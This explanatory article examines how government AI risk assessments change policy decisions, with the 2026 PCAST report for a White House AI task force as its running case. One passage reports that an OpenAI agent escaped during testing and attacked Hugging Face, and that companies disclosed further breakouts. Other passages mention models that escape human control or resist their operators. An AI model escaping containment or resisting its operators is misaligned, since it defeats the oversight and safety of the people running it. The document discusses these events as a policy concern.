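# What makes government AI risk assessments change policy decisions

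## What these assessments are and three ways governments use them

A government AI risk assessment is a report, review or set of tests in which experts work out for a government what dangers advanced AI poses. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied what governments do with the expert advice they pay for, mostly in education, health and anti-poverty policy, and the terms they developed apply to AI with little change.

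On 15 October 2026 a White House task force on AI held its first official meeting and agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the council must evaluate AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of AI models. The task force has 120 days for its own work, until about mid-February 2027.

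Even if the council delivers a careful report on time, it is not obvious what would count as success. An agency might write a rule that it would not otherwise have written. Officials might write no rule but change their view of where the danger lies. Or the White House might quote the report to support a policy it had already chosen, which would make the report famous without changing the policy.

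### Four kinds of assessment

The PCAST report is a one-off commissioned report, which means a sponsor chose a group to answer a set question. Carol Weiss, in *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to the American Evaluation Association, explained why politicians like this arrangement. The panel members, who usually come from industry, labour, government and the universities, settle their differences among themselves and deliver a consensus that politicians can embrace without fearing much opposition. But once the report is delivered, nobody necessarily has the job of promoting it.

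A standing testing institute has permanent staff who test AI systems repeatedly and can track how the results change. The best-known example is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and is a directorate of the science and technology department. AISI found, for instance, that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

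In a scientific synthesis, experts gather existing research and set out what conclusions it supports. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Its advisory panel was drawn from more than 30 countries and international organisations, and it was written for many governments rather than to inform a particular decision.

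The last kind is technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects, in this case for a legislature. The US Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment, which Weiss listed in 1987 among four agencies that "pour out a cascade of reports" for members. The nearest recent American example on AI is looser, because legislators led the work themselves instead of leaving it to a standing office. A House of Representatives task force under the congressmen Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu published a report in December 2024, in which the House Science Committee (2026) counted 66 key findings.

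### Sponsor, assessor and decision-maker

Every assessment involves three roles. The sponsor is the official or body with the authority to request the work, set its scope and receive the result. The assessor does the work. The decision-maker has the power to change a rule, budget or programme in response.

The sponsor of the PCAST report is the task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026), and the assessor is PCAST. The decision-maker is harder to name. PCAST advises the President (White House, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, 2026), but many agencies and Congress hold power over cyber defence, biosecurity and the accountability of AI companies.

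That difficulty is normal. Weiss complained in the 1987 address that evaluators kept picturing a "benevolent despot" who would listen to their results and put them into practice. She argued that most large decisions come from many people with different interests, and that some are never formally made. Instead, several offices each take a small step that closes off an option, and people notice only afterwards that those steps have set a policy. An assessor who writes for a single decision-maker may therefore be addressing someone who lacks the power to decide.

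The roles also overlap. AISI is part of the government department it serves, and the House task force members who made the assessment could later vote on their own findings.

All of these assessments go through much the same steps from request to decision. A sponsor asks for the work and writes the terms of reference, which state what the assessment must cover, by when and for whom, and so determine which risks get attention. The assessor then needs access to evidence, which for AI often means access to a company's models, and reports the findings after testing or reviewing. Readers decide whether to believe the findings. Finally, somebody with power acts on the assessment, responds to it, quotes it or ignores it. A failure at an early step can be invisible later. For example, people who read a sound report on three risks can't tell from it that a fourth risk, which nobody asked about, was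 larger.

### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use, and non-use

A hypothetical finding helps distinguish the outcomes. An assessor gives a publicly available AI model to people with no training in hacking and has them try to break into copies of the control systems used by a country's water companies. They succeed in four attempts out of ten.

*Instrumental use* means applying a finding to a particular decision and changing the decision because of it. For example, the head of the water regulator plans to give companies 90 days to repair known software flaws, but cuts the deadline to 14 days after reading the finding.

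The second half of that definition makes it stricter than the one in the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012). That review of the field, by a committee of American scholars, requires only that officials apply research directly to decision making. But if the regulator had already settled on 14 days and the report only reassured it, no decision changed. Researchers at the William T. Grant Foundation, which funds studies of how officials use evidence, ask whether evidence alters "what would have otherwise occurred without it".

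*Conceptual use* means that a finding changes how officials understand a problem, without settling any one decision. For example, an assessment might convince civil servants that a teenager could attack a water system, when they had thought only a few hostile states could. No rule would change that year, but they would start asking different questions about budgets and staffing.

*Symbolic use* means citing an assessment, or using its existence, to justify or delay something for reasons other than its findings. A minister who decided last year to merge two cyber agencies to save money quotes the finding in the speech announcing the merger. Another minister, under pressure to bring in a new law, replies that it would be wrong to act before the assessor has finished a second round of tests. Because the second minister relies only on the work being under way, symbolic use can begin on the day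 a sponsor commissions an assessment.

*Non-use* means that the assessment is delivered but has no traceable effect of any of the three kinds. For example, the water report arrives a week after an election, when the official who asked for it has moved to another department, and the successor files it. The report may still have an effect that nobody can trace, such as when the successor half remembers a page of it three years later.

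### The puzzle of the 1970s

These terms came out of a disappointment. In the 1960s the US federal government began to pay for social research on a new scale. The Coleman study of public schools, which Congress ordered in 1964, covered 600,000 students and 60,000 teachers in 4,000 schools. The National Research Council recounts that large experiments followed on a negative income tax, housing allowances, health insurance and other subjects. Banfield (1977), in *Policy Science as Metaphysical Madness*, put federal spending on applied social science at about $235 million in 1965 and called the business that grew from it a "growth industry".

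Academics then began to check what had become of the research. The political scientist Evert Lindquist told Dale (2003), in *In Conversation*, that in the 1970s they found policymakers often had not used it, and policies supposedly based on research often had not worked. Weiss had experienced the first problem herself. In the 1960s the government asked her to evaluate a programme in President Johnson's War on Poverty, and she heard nothing back after completing three volumes.

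Nathan Caplan, whose team had interviewed 204 senior civil servants and political appointees, offered one explanation. He described researchers and policymakers as "two communities" with separate languages, values and rewards. Researchers gain by adding complications and keeping a question open, while politicians want a plain lesson that leads to action, and they want it soon. If this divide is the problem, go-betweens can help. Caplan proposed a group of people with experience on both sides who could turn findings into usable advice and policy problems into researchable questions. AISI, which has scientists inside a government department, comes fairly close to this idea.

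Caplan's own interviews reveal a weakness in the two-communities account. *When Do Environmental Decision Makers Use Social Science?*, Romsdahl's survey of the field, reports that the reason officials gave most often for not using relevant research was that its implications were politically unfeasible. An official who gives that reason may have understood the research well, in which case a translator would not have helped. The National Research Council also objects that the two-communities account lists many obstacles on each side, from late reports and technical prose to officials who never spell out what they want to know, but gives little guidance on which of them matter most.

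Weiss questioned what it means to "use" research. For the study behind her 1977 paper, *Research for Policy's Sake*, her team summarized 50 pieces of mental health research in two-page abstracts. They asked officials and others in the field how likely they would be to rely on the findings if the issue came up. Weiss concluded that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems", a line that Conaway, a former research chief at the Massachusetts education department, quotes as the heart of the paper. Weiss called this kind of use "enlightenment", and scholars now call it conceptual use.

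If Weiss was right, much of what looked like non-use in the 1970s was a kind of use that nobody had thought to look for. But the evidence was limited, as she acknowledged in a later talk recorded in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*. The interviewers had asked people whether they would use a study, which doesn't show that they did.

### Weiss's seven models

In 1979 Weiss published a fuller list of seven models of what using research could mean, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. Most of the models are similar to one of the three uses.

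| Weiss's model | How research meets policy | Nearest use |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-driven | A discovery opens up a possibility, and others develop and apply it | Instrumental |
| Problem-solving | Officials face a decision, lack some information, and find or commission research that supplies it | Instrumental |
| Interactive | Researchers, officials, journalists and interest groups pool what they know while trying to make sense of a problem | Instrumental or conceptual |
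| Political | People who have already taken a side pick up research that supports it | Symbolic |
| Tactical | An agency points to its research to deflect criticism or gain prestige | Symbolic |
| Enlightenment | Ideas from many studies spread and change how people think about an issue | Conceptual |
| Intellectual enterprise | Research and policy influence each other, and both follow the fashions of the period | Conceptual, loosely |

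Most people who commission an assessment probably have the problem-solving model in mind, which Weiss called "wildly optimistic". A commissioned study can settle a decision only if the decision is well defined and there are people with the authority to make it. The issue has to depend at least partly on information, and somebody has to have worked out which information. The researchers then have to supply it in terms that fit the choice, with clear and well-supported findings, while the decision-makers are still considering the question. The decision-makers have to understand the findings, which must not run against strong political interests. Weiss allowed that all this sometimes happens, usually for small and narrow decisions.

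The PCAST report already meets some of these conditions, since it has three set topics and a sponsor with a deadline. However, experts could write a hundred pages on a topic like "model control and accountability" without addressing any decision an agency has to make.

Weiss thought the knowledge-driven model was rare in social science, partly because social findings are seldom compelling and do not readily turn into technologies. The model may suit tests of AI systems better, because they can give firmer results than most social surveys. But another reason she gave applies equally to AI. Policymaking bodies are unlikely to be receptive to even a solid result until people agree that a condition is a pressing problem, have taken it into politics, and have roughly settled what action is possible.

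The seventh model is hardly a kind of use, because influence runs in both directions. Intellectual fashion affects what funders will pay for, and so what researchers can study. This influence matters most at the start of an AI assessment, when a sponsor chooses which risks to cover.

Later scholars shortened Weiss's list and added to it. The National Research Council lists her categories as instrumental, conceptual, tactical and imposed use, and adds ritual use from other authors, in which an organisation collects information without really intending to take it seriously. Symbolic use, as defined above, includes both tactical and ritual use. Imposed use, where a mandate obliges officials to apply research, describes why they use it, so the use itself can still be instrumental or symbolic. The William T. Grant Foundation also lists "process use", meaning what people learn by taking part in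 a study, and most of that is conceptual.

### Why the types overlap

These categories describe how a particular person uses an assessment, so the same assessment can fit more than one. In the invented case, the regulator shortens a deadline because of the water finding, a civil servant with no say over deadlines changes her view of the threat, and a minister quotes the finding to defend a merger that had nothing to do with water. All three could have read the same page, so calling the report "instrumental" or "symbolic" makes sense only if one specifies who used it and for what.

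One kind of use can also lead to another. For example, a senator who made up his mind long ago might quote the finding in a debate only to support his position. It could still convince two colleagues who had no view to change their votes, so that the bill passes by one. The senator's symbolic use would then have led to instrumental use by his colleagues. Weiss allowed for this in the political model, noting that research with ready-made partisans has a better chance of affecting the outcome. The National Research Council similarly defends officials who cite evidence for show, on the grounds that once they argue from evidence, their opponents find it harder to ignore.

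It is also hard to know what officials were thinking when they used an assessment. The National Research Council doubts that officials themselves can draw sharp distinctions when they explain how they used a piece of knowledge, and a minister who quotes a finding may not remember whether the conviction or the finding came first. Landry, in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, reports a harsher criticism, that conceptual and symbolic use are catch-all categories. The criticism has some force for conceptual use, because the sponsor of almost any ignored report can claim that it changed how officials think, and that claim is very hard to disprove.

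## How to tell whether an assessment changed a decision

It is easier to check whether an assessment changed a decision than whether it changed how people think, because a decision has a date and is usually written down. But the check still requires comparing the decision with what the government would have done without the assessment, which nobody can observe.

### The counterfactual definition

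The effect of an assessment on a decision is a difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(decision with the assessment) − P(decision without it)

Suppose a ministry is considering requiring AI companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Officials have a draft, the largest companies don't object, and a well-informed observer would put the chance of the rule at 60%. An assessor then recommends the rule, and six months later the ministry adopts it. The assessor will probably list this as a success, but because the rule was already 60% likely, the report raised its chance by at most 40 percentage points, and by that much only if it made adoption certain. If the report raised the chance to 75%, its effect was 15 points.

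Suppose 60 of 100 ministries in the same position would adopt the rule without an assessment, and 75 would adopt it with one. If the assessment never dissuades a ministry from adopting the rule, it caused 15 of the 75 adoptions, or one in five. Someone who looked only at ministries that received the assessment would count all 75 as successes.

The effect can also be negative. Suppose ministers are 60% likely to make a rule, and an assessment then finds that the danger is smaller than people feared. If the chance of the rule falls to 10%, the effect is −50 points, whereas recommending the rule could have raised the chance by at most 40. If ministers then drop the rule, an observer looking for new rules would call this non-use.

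Before estimating an assessment's effect, an analyst has to decide what counts as a change and what to compare the decision with. If the ministry would have made the same rule two years later, the assessment changed only the date, though two years is a long time for a technology that changes every month. Officials who had never seen the report might have read another one with the same finding, in which case the report had little effect, however heavily they relied on it. When a minister cites an unfinished study as a reason to wait, the right comparison is with what would have happened if nobody had commissioned the study.

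Ministers also often want to act on a risk before they ask for a report on it. Action would therefore tend to follow reports even if no report had ever changed a decision.

Researchers can't observe the second probability directly. They have to estimate it, and quite often they measure something else instead.

### Asking officials and researchers

The cheapest method is to ask officials what they did. Amara, Ouimet and Landry (2004), in *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research in Government Agencies*, surveyed 833 Canadian officials. The officials reported conceptual use more often than instrumental use, which fits what Weiss concluded in the 1970s. The factors that predicted one kind of use did not always predict the others.

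When asked whether they used an assessment, officials may overstate or understate its influence. Civil servants know they are supposed to use evidence, which gives them a reason to say they do. But Davies and Nutley (2008) point out in *Learning More About How Research-Based Knowledge Gets Used*, a guide for people who study the subject, that officials may also use research without being aware of it, after somebody has built it into a procedure or an assessment tool. For example, an official working through a security checklist for AI systems may not know that one of the items came from a government test.

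Other researchers measure the use of research in stages. In 1980 Jack Knott and Aaron Wildavsky proposed a scale that begins when officials receive a piece of research and rises towards its effect on policy. Landry and two colleagues at Laval University turned this into a six-rung ladder. In January 1998 they sent a questionnaire to 3,252 social scientists at 55 Canadian universities, and 1,229 gave usable answers. A researcher reached a rung by saying that what it described had happened at least "sometimes" in the past five years.

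| Rung | What the researcher reports | Researchers who cleared it |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | I sent my results to the practitioners concerned | 868 |
| Cognition | They read and understood my reports | 800 |
| Reference | They cited my work in their own reports and plans | 630 |
| Effort | They tried to adopt my results | 534 |
| Influence | My results influenced their decisions | 460 |
| Application | They applied my results or built on them | 412 |

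A third of the researchers reached the top level. The largest drop was at the lowest level, where 361 had rarely or never sent their results to anyone outside the university. Nearly half of the others reached the top level.

The best predictor of climbing was how receptive researchers thought their users were, including whether users found the research relevant, credible and well timed. Receptivity predicted success at each of the first five rungs. At the bottom rung, a 10% rise in the receptivity score went with a 5.5% higher chance of success, compared with 1.3% for the same rise in researchers' own efforts to disseminate their work. Personal and institutional links with users helped at the two lowest rungs but made no detectable difference above them. Surprisingly, focusing projects on users' needs made no difference at any rung.

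The ladder helps show where a report got stuck. For a commissioned AI assessment, the bottom rung is hardly an obstacle, because the sponsor ordered the report and will receive it. PCAST's report to the White House task force will therefore start on a rung that 361 Canadian academics in Landry's survey never reached. Its problems are more likely to come higher up, where most of the factors in the survey did little to explain who succeeded.

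The ladder is a weak measure of effect, though. The researchers were grading their own influence, and "sometimes" in five years is an easy standard to meet. Davies and Nutley object that such scales imply a fixed sequence, when a minister might act on a telephoned warning that no official ever cites. The ladder also doesn't compare the outcome with what would have happened anyway. If officials read, cited and adopted the 72-hour recommendation, it would reach the top rung even if the ministry would have made the rule without it.

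### Counting citations and accepted recommendations

Citations are easy to count, and a few researchers have tracked them beyond academic journals, in policy documents and professional guidance. Davies and Nutley think such counts reveal comparatively little about effects outside universities. The counts include ministers who quote an assessment only for show, and may miss regulators who change a rule because of an assessment but don't cite it.

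The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tracks what happens to each of its recommendations. It made 1,833 new recommendations in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report* for that year. By January 2026, agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations GAO had made five years earlier, according to Legis1. GAO also publishes a long-running series of reports on duplicated federal programmes. By March 2026, Congress and the agencies had fully addressed 72% of the 2,148 recommendations in that series and partly addressed another 5%, according to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*.

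These figures are remarkable next to the disappointments of the 1970s, but they don't measure how much the recommendations changed what agencies did. An assessor could get a perfect score by recommending only what agencies already planned to do. If agencies would have taken half of the recommended steps anyway, an acceptance rate of 77% would correspond to an average effect of 27 percentage points, but we can't tell from the published rate whether half is too high or too low. A simple rate also gives a corrected form the same weight as a new safety programme.

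GAO adopted the five-year rate in fiscal 2025. Giving agencies a long time to act is fair because big reforms are slow, but it also leaves more time for an election, a scandal or a new agency head to cause the same change.

It is hard to tell how much an assessment contributed to a large law. GAO reports that its work contributed to several provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025, including limits on the taxes that states levy on health care providers. The Congressional Budget Office expects those limits to save $191 billion over a decade. GAO may well have contributed, but Congress might have passed the same limits anyway. An assessor's work can also prompt a lot of activity but no decision. In February 2026, 277 of GAO's recommendations to Congress were still open. According to GAO's *Recommendations for Congress*, members had introduced bills that would have at least partly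 addressed 103 of them if passed, a response that ranks as "effort" on the Canadian ladder.

Acceptance rates are also less useful for AI because many assessments contain no recommendations to accept. The International AI Safety Report is one example. Another is AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models, which a government could respond to in many ways.

### Reconstructing a single decision

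In process tracing, an investigator uses drafts, minutes, emails and interviews to work out how a particular decision came about. The investigator lists the possible explanations and asks what evidence would be in the files if each were true.

The hypothetical water regulator cut the repair deadline from 90 days to 14. If the assessor's finding was the cause, a draft from the week before the report should still have the 90-day deadline, and a memo from the week after should mention the break-ins. If the cause was an attack on a water company two months earlier, the drafts should have started to change then. The most useful clues fit one explanation and would be odd under the others, such as an unusual threshold that appeared first in the assessment and then in the rule.

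Davies and Nutley note that researchers can trace a report forward to its effects or work back from a decision to what influenced it. Those who trace forward have to decide where to look and how long to wait, while those who work back have to separate many influences that acted at once. Davies and Nutley also doubt that a single study will usually have much visible impact, since research tends to act slowly and in combination with other research. Some evaluators turn this kind of evidence into scores, which make cases easier to compare but are still judgements. In a review of charity-funded arthritis research that Davies and Nutley describe, for example, the evaluators gathered evidence on 16 cases and had panels of experts rate the returns in five categories, from published papers to wider economic benefits.

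Process tracing tends to overstate an assessment's influence. An investigator who looks for traces of a report will usually find some, and people rarely choose to investigate a report that was ignored. The files also contain only what officials were willing to write down, and much of the record on AI and national security is secret. Even a very good reconstruction shows only that a finding entered the discussion, not what would have happened if it hadn't. Still, there is often no better method for studying a one-off decision.

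### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

Random assignment is the most direct way to estimate the second probability, because it creates two groups that are alike on average, only one of which receives the findings. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues did this with 1,818 mayors at a convention in Brasília in late 2016. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers, where the presenter went through the results of several trials and handed out a short brief. The other 937 received no invitation. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which group a town belonged to telephoned the town halls and reached somebody in 81% of them.

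Of the invited mayors, 37.9% attended. Those who came were younger and more often had degrees, so comparing them directly with the mayors who stayed away would have been misleading. The researchers instead compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones, then scaled up the difference to account for the invited mayors who didn't attend.

In the control group, 31.7% used tax reminders. Attending the session raised use by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. Averaged over all the invited mayors, including those who did not attend, the effect was roughly four points.

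If the control group's rate is a fair baseline, about 42% of the towns whose mayors attended were using reminders afterwards, and about 32% would have used them anyway. Under the counterfactual definition, the session's effect is the difference, about 10 percentage points. Crediting the session with every attending mayor's town that used reminders would overstate its effect by a factor of about four.

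It is less clear that the research findings caused the change. Mayors and tax officials in the treated towns had more accurate views of how well the letters worked, and officials in a companion experiment revised their beliefs when they saw research results. But Hjort and colleagues concede that some mayors may only have learned that such letters exist, and that a recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well. This matters to anyone planning an assessment, because a recommendation costs far less than a year of testing.

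The conditions were also very favourable to adoption. Reminder letters are cheap, and almost nobody opposes them. Brazilian mayors have a good deal of personal power over local policy, so they are about as close as real politicians get to the "benevolent despot" Weiss accused evaluators of imagining. Even so, more than half of the towns whose mayors attended were not using reminders when the interviewers called.

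### What American cities did with their own trials

One would expect governments to act more readily on evidence they helped produce. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) studied 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which tests small changes to the way governments write to people. In one trial, some people with unpaid traffic fines got the city's usual letter and others got a simpler one, and the researchers counted who paid within three months. City staff helped design the trials and dealt with legal and political objections beforehand.

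From March 2021, the three economists spent a year asking the departments what they had sent out since the trials. In 20 of the 73 trials (27%), the city had gone on to use a version it had tested.

The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a change. They adopted 25% of the changes that had no effect or a harmful one, 25% of those with a positive but statistically uncertain effect, and 30% of those with a clearly positive effect. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third, but there were so few trials that this difference could be chance. Staff recalled the result correctly in 14 of the 15 cases where the question came up, so poor memory doesn't seem to explain the weak link between evidence and adoption.

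Adoption depended on whether the city had been sending the letter before the trial. In 21 trials, staff changed a mailing the city already sent, and the city adopted the new version in 14 (67%). In the other 52, the mailing was new, and the city adopted it in 6 (12%). Before the results came out, 118 researchers, officials and others had predicted, on average, a gap of 11 percentage points, but the actual gap was 55. Cities even abandoned two new mailings that had each raised the response rate by more than 20 percentage points.

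DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organisational inertia. An existing letter already has staff, a budget and a send date, so somebody only has to change the wording. When the trial of a new letter ends, somebody has to decide to keep sending it, and usually nobody does. In the new-mailing trials that led to no adoption, the cities sent no letter at all afterwards, rather than one with different wording.

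The economists checked other explanations for the gap. It was just as large for emails as for paper letters, which suggests that printing and postage were not the problem. It also persisted among trials within a single city, so it can't simply be that better-run cities had more letters to begin with. However, nobody assigned the trials at random to old and new mailings, so some difference that the economists couldn't measure may account for part of the gap. They found some support in other settings. In research they cite on projects funded by the US aid agency, innovations that used an existing distribution channel were three times as likely to spread widely. The economists' own reanalysis of the Brazilian data suggests that the session had more influence on towns that already sent letters, although a different statistical model fits those data too.

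Evidence helped cities choose what to send when a routine already ensured that they would send something. Among the 21 existing mailings, cities adopted 45% of the changes without a statistically significant benefit and 90% of those with one. Each group had only about ten trials, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the difference is large. In the six trials where a city tested several new versions and kept one, it kept the most effective version five times. Where there was no routine, cities often failed to act on good results. The economists estimate that the cities obtained only a third of the improvement they would have had by adopting every change that worked.

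The economists also asked city officials what would most help them adopt successful changes. Officials ranked priority from senior decision-makers first, ahead of money, staff and training, and ranked stronger evidence and reminders last.

The trials also had some less direct effects. One department stopped sending text reminders about court hearings after its trial but began to use similar wording in texts about citations. Such borrowing was more common when the trial had found a large effect, and it didn't depend on whether the mailing was new. The information is patchy because it comes from remarks staff happened to make, but it suggests that strong evidence may do more to spread an idea than to secure the particular decision researchers are watching.

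### From city mailings to decisions about advanced AI

The 10-point effect and the 27% chance of adoption come from cheap letters that nobody lobbied against, so there is no reason to expect either figure to hold for a government AI assessment. If a government proposes to license the most capable AI models, wealthy companies may oppose it, and several agencies and a legislature may all have to agree. The decision may also come up only once, in which case there is no control group and no average effect to measure.

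These differences suggest that evidence has less effect on contested decisions than it had in the trials. DellaVigna and colleagues expect political barriers to be higher in other settings. But an AI risk assessment could also have more effect than the evidence in the trials. City officials said they most lacked their leaders' attention, which a reminder about traffic fines was never likely to get. A credible finding that an AI model can help amateurs attack a water supply might get it. We can't tell from the trials which of these matters more. Research on government commissions is a better guide because it deals with larger decisions, though it lacks random assignment.

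A city trial also tests the remedy itself, so if more people pay their fines, the letter works. Most AI assessments measure a danger without testing a remedy. Officials who accept that a model helps amateurs attack water systems could restrict the model, make water companies repair their software faster or decide that the risk is tolerable, and people who agree on the finding can still dispute any of these responses. Nobody can find out in three months whether a rule has prevented a rare catastrophe, either.

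The result about routines probably carries over best, because little in the explanation depends on letters. An agency that already sets deadlines for repairing software can use them to act on a finding about software flaws. There may be no existing deadline, form or office for acting on a finding about AI systems that escape human control. If PCAST delivers equally strong chapters on cybersecurity and on the control of AI models, the experience of the cities implies that the cybersecurity chapter is more likely to change something, even if the other risk is larger. This extrapolates far from 73 mailings, but observers will be able to compare it with what agencies do in 2027.

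An agency that revises its deadlines every year might have tightened them without an assessment, so the assessment may deserve only a little credit for that change. An agency is much less likely to create a new testing programme or licensing office unprompted. Assessments probably lead to new programmes less often than to tighter deadlines, but when one does, it deserves more of the credit.

### Signs to look for

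No government is likely to give an AI assessment to a random half of its ministers, so anybody who wants to judge its effect has to rely on indirect signs. The most useful are these:

- A dated record shows what the decision-maker intended before the findings arrived. It might be a draft rule, a budget or a speech. Without one, the baseline is guesswork.
- The decision matches the assessment in some specific detail, such as a threshold or a test, that officials were unlikely to have come up with independently.
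- Somebody with power acted against an earlier position. Support from a minister who already wanted the rule is weak evidence.
- Similar agencies or governments that faced the same risk without the assessment decided differently.
- There was no other likely cause at about the same time, such as a cyberattack, an election or a court ruling.
- The money, staff or legal force behind the decision is still there a year later.

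## How a senior sponsor shapes which risks are studied

These signs can't appear for a risk that nobody assessed. In commissioned work, the sponsor usually picks which risks to study before the assessor has gathered any evidence about which are large. The sponsor also has a say in who does the work, how long they have, and which parts are made public.

### What a sponsor supplies

A senior sponsor is worth having because they can provide authority, money, access and an audience, though many experts study AI risks without one.

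President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, the task force that agreed to commission the PCAST report, has four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology lead. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that no law gives the task force powers of its own. Its authority comes from the President, who can tell agencies to cooperate with an assessor and act on the findings.

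Money has less influence than usual on what the council studies, because its members are volunteers. A testing institute has to pay for engineers and computing power, so whoever controls its budget can influence its choice of topics every year.

Access to confidential evidence may matter more. The Commerce Department already runs voluntary reviews of new AI models, and *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have gone through them. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. If the task force shares what the reviewers and agencies know, the council could examine evidence that university researchers have no right to see.

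The audience is unusually powerful because the task force also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The American city officials whom DellaVigna and colleagues questioned said that priority from senior decision-makers would help them most in adopting a successful change. A report that senior officials have asked for already has some of that priority.

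### How a sponsor can shape the result

The sponsor first chooses the topic, and that choice probably matters most. PCAST also published a report on AI in April 2024, under President Biden, but it was about using AI to speed up scientific research. The White House's *PCAST Releases Report on Supercharging Research* (2024) lists the report's recommendations, which included principles for managing the risk of inaccurate or biased findings when scientists use AI. Two and a half years later, a different president's task force asked the council about cyberattacks, biosecurity and the control of AI models.

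Circumstances had changed along with the president. In summer 2026, one of OpenAI's agents escaped during testing and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed a series of similar breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). After that, almost any sponsor might have asked about control.

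The terms of reference then narrow the topic to three areas, which do not include job losses, discrimination, election interference, environmental damage from AI or the concentration of power in a few companies. The council could still raise these subjects, but nobody has asked it to. The phrase "model control and accountability" could cover either AI systems that escape human control or the more familiar question of who is liable when a product does damage, so the council could satisfy the sponsor by writing mostly about liability.

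A sponsor can discourage a remedy without forbidding it. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Kupor told Curi that the group is under orders from the President not to let innovation be bottlenecked, and warned against regulation based on "a static set of knowledge". A council member who reads this will know that a proposal to license AI models would be unwelcome.

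Some of the most practical work went to other people. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the safety accord that AI executives signed in September. Michael is building a system through which AI companies report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government. Kupor is consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries. When the task force met again on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting incidents. Incident reporting is a large part of what "accountability" could mean, so officials may settle much of that question before they read the council's chapter on accountability.

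A senior sponsor can also influence which risks are studied by choosing the panel's members. In March 2026 Trump named 13 members of PCAST, almost all of them current or former chief executives of large technology companies (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sergey Brin, a former president of Google's parent company. The only university scientist is the physicist John Martinis, whereas eight of the 15 members in Trump's first term were university scientists. Going by the posts that Taylor lists, nobody on the council specialises in biosecurity. The council can have up to 24 members and the White House promised more appointments, so the balance could change before the council reports.

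AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026) quotes the executive order that set up the council as requiring "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation", which leaves a sponsor a lot of room in choosing members. R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* (2026) reports in its headline that the stake is in AI. Some members will therefore be assessing how well the government can hold their own companies to account.

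The administration sponsoring the assessment is also divided. Curi reports that Bessent and the President's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight of AI companies, while David Sacks and Michael are wary of rules that might slow development. In March the White House named Sacks one of PCAST's two co-chairs, so the side wary of such rules has a leading role in writing the assessment.

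The UN chose its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI very differently, selecting 40 scientists from more than 2,600 candidates across 140 countries, according to Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. But none of them has the direct access to the Treasury Secretary that several members of PCAST probably have.

A short deadline favours risks that others have already studied. The task force's 120 days run out on 12 February 2027, so the council's report will be most useful if it arrives some weeks earlier. In that time a panel can review existing research and interview people, but it can hardly design and run new tests. On cyberattacks, the council can draw on GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment from November. It describes an attacker who used several AI agents to test malicious code against security products, and a low-skilled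 attacker who broke into devices with stolen passwords and commercial AI services. The council will probably find less existing evidence on how to keep control of a model that resists its operators.

Finally, a sponsor may control the release. An official who receives a report first can publish it at once, wait until the decision has been made, or put out a summary that plays down the awkward parts. The UN panel avoided this by taking responsibility for publication itself, and says it had "full discretion" over its report's contents (Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, 2026). A sponsor's influence over a standing institute can be less formal. Staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

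There was no sign of a finished PCAST report in early December 2026, when the task force had about ten weeks left.

### The argument for agenda skew

Agenda skew is a systematic gap between the risks that governments assess and those they would assess if they chose by size and uncertainty alone. The argument that senior sponsors cause it has four premises:

1. An assessment rarely influences a government unless a senior official sponsors it.
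2. Officials sponsor work on risks that they are responsible for, can do something about and would not be blamed for.
3. Some of the largest or least understood risks don't fit that description, because they cross departments, lie far in the future or come partly from the sponsor's own policies.
4. Nobody else studies those risks well enough, and for a powerful enough audience, to make up for it.

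If all four are true, governments will know least about some of the risks that most need study.

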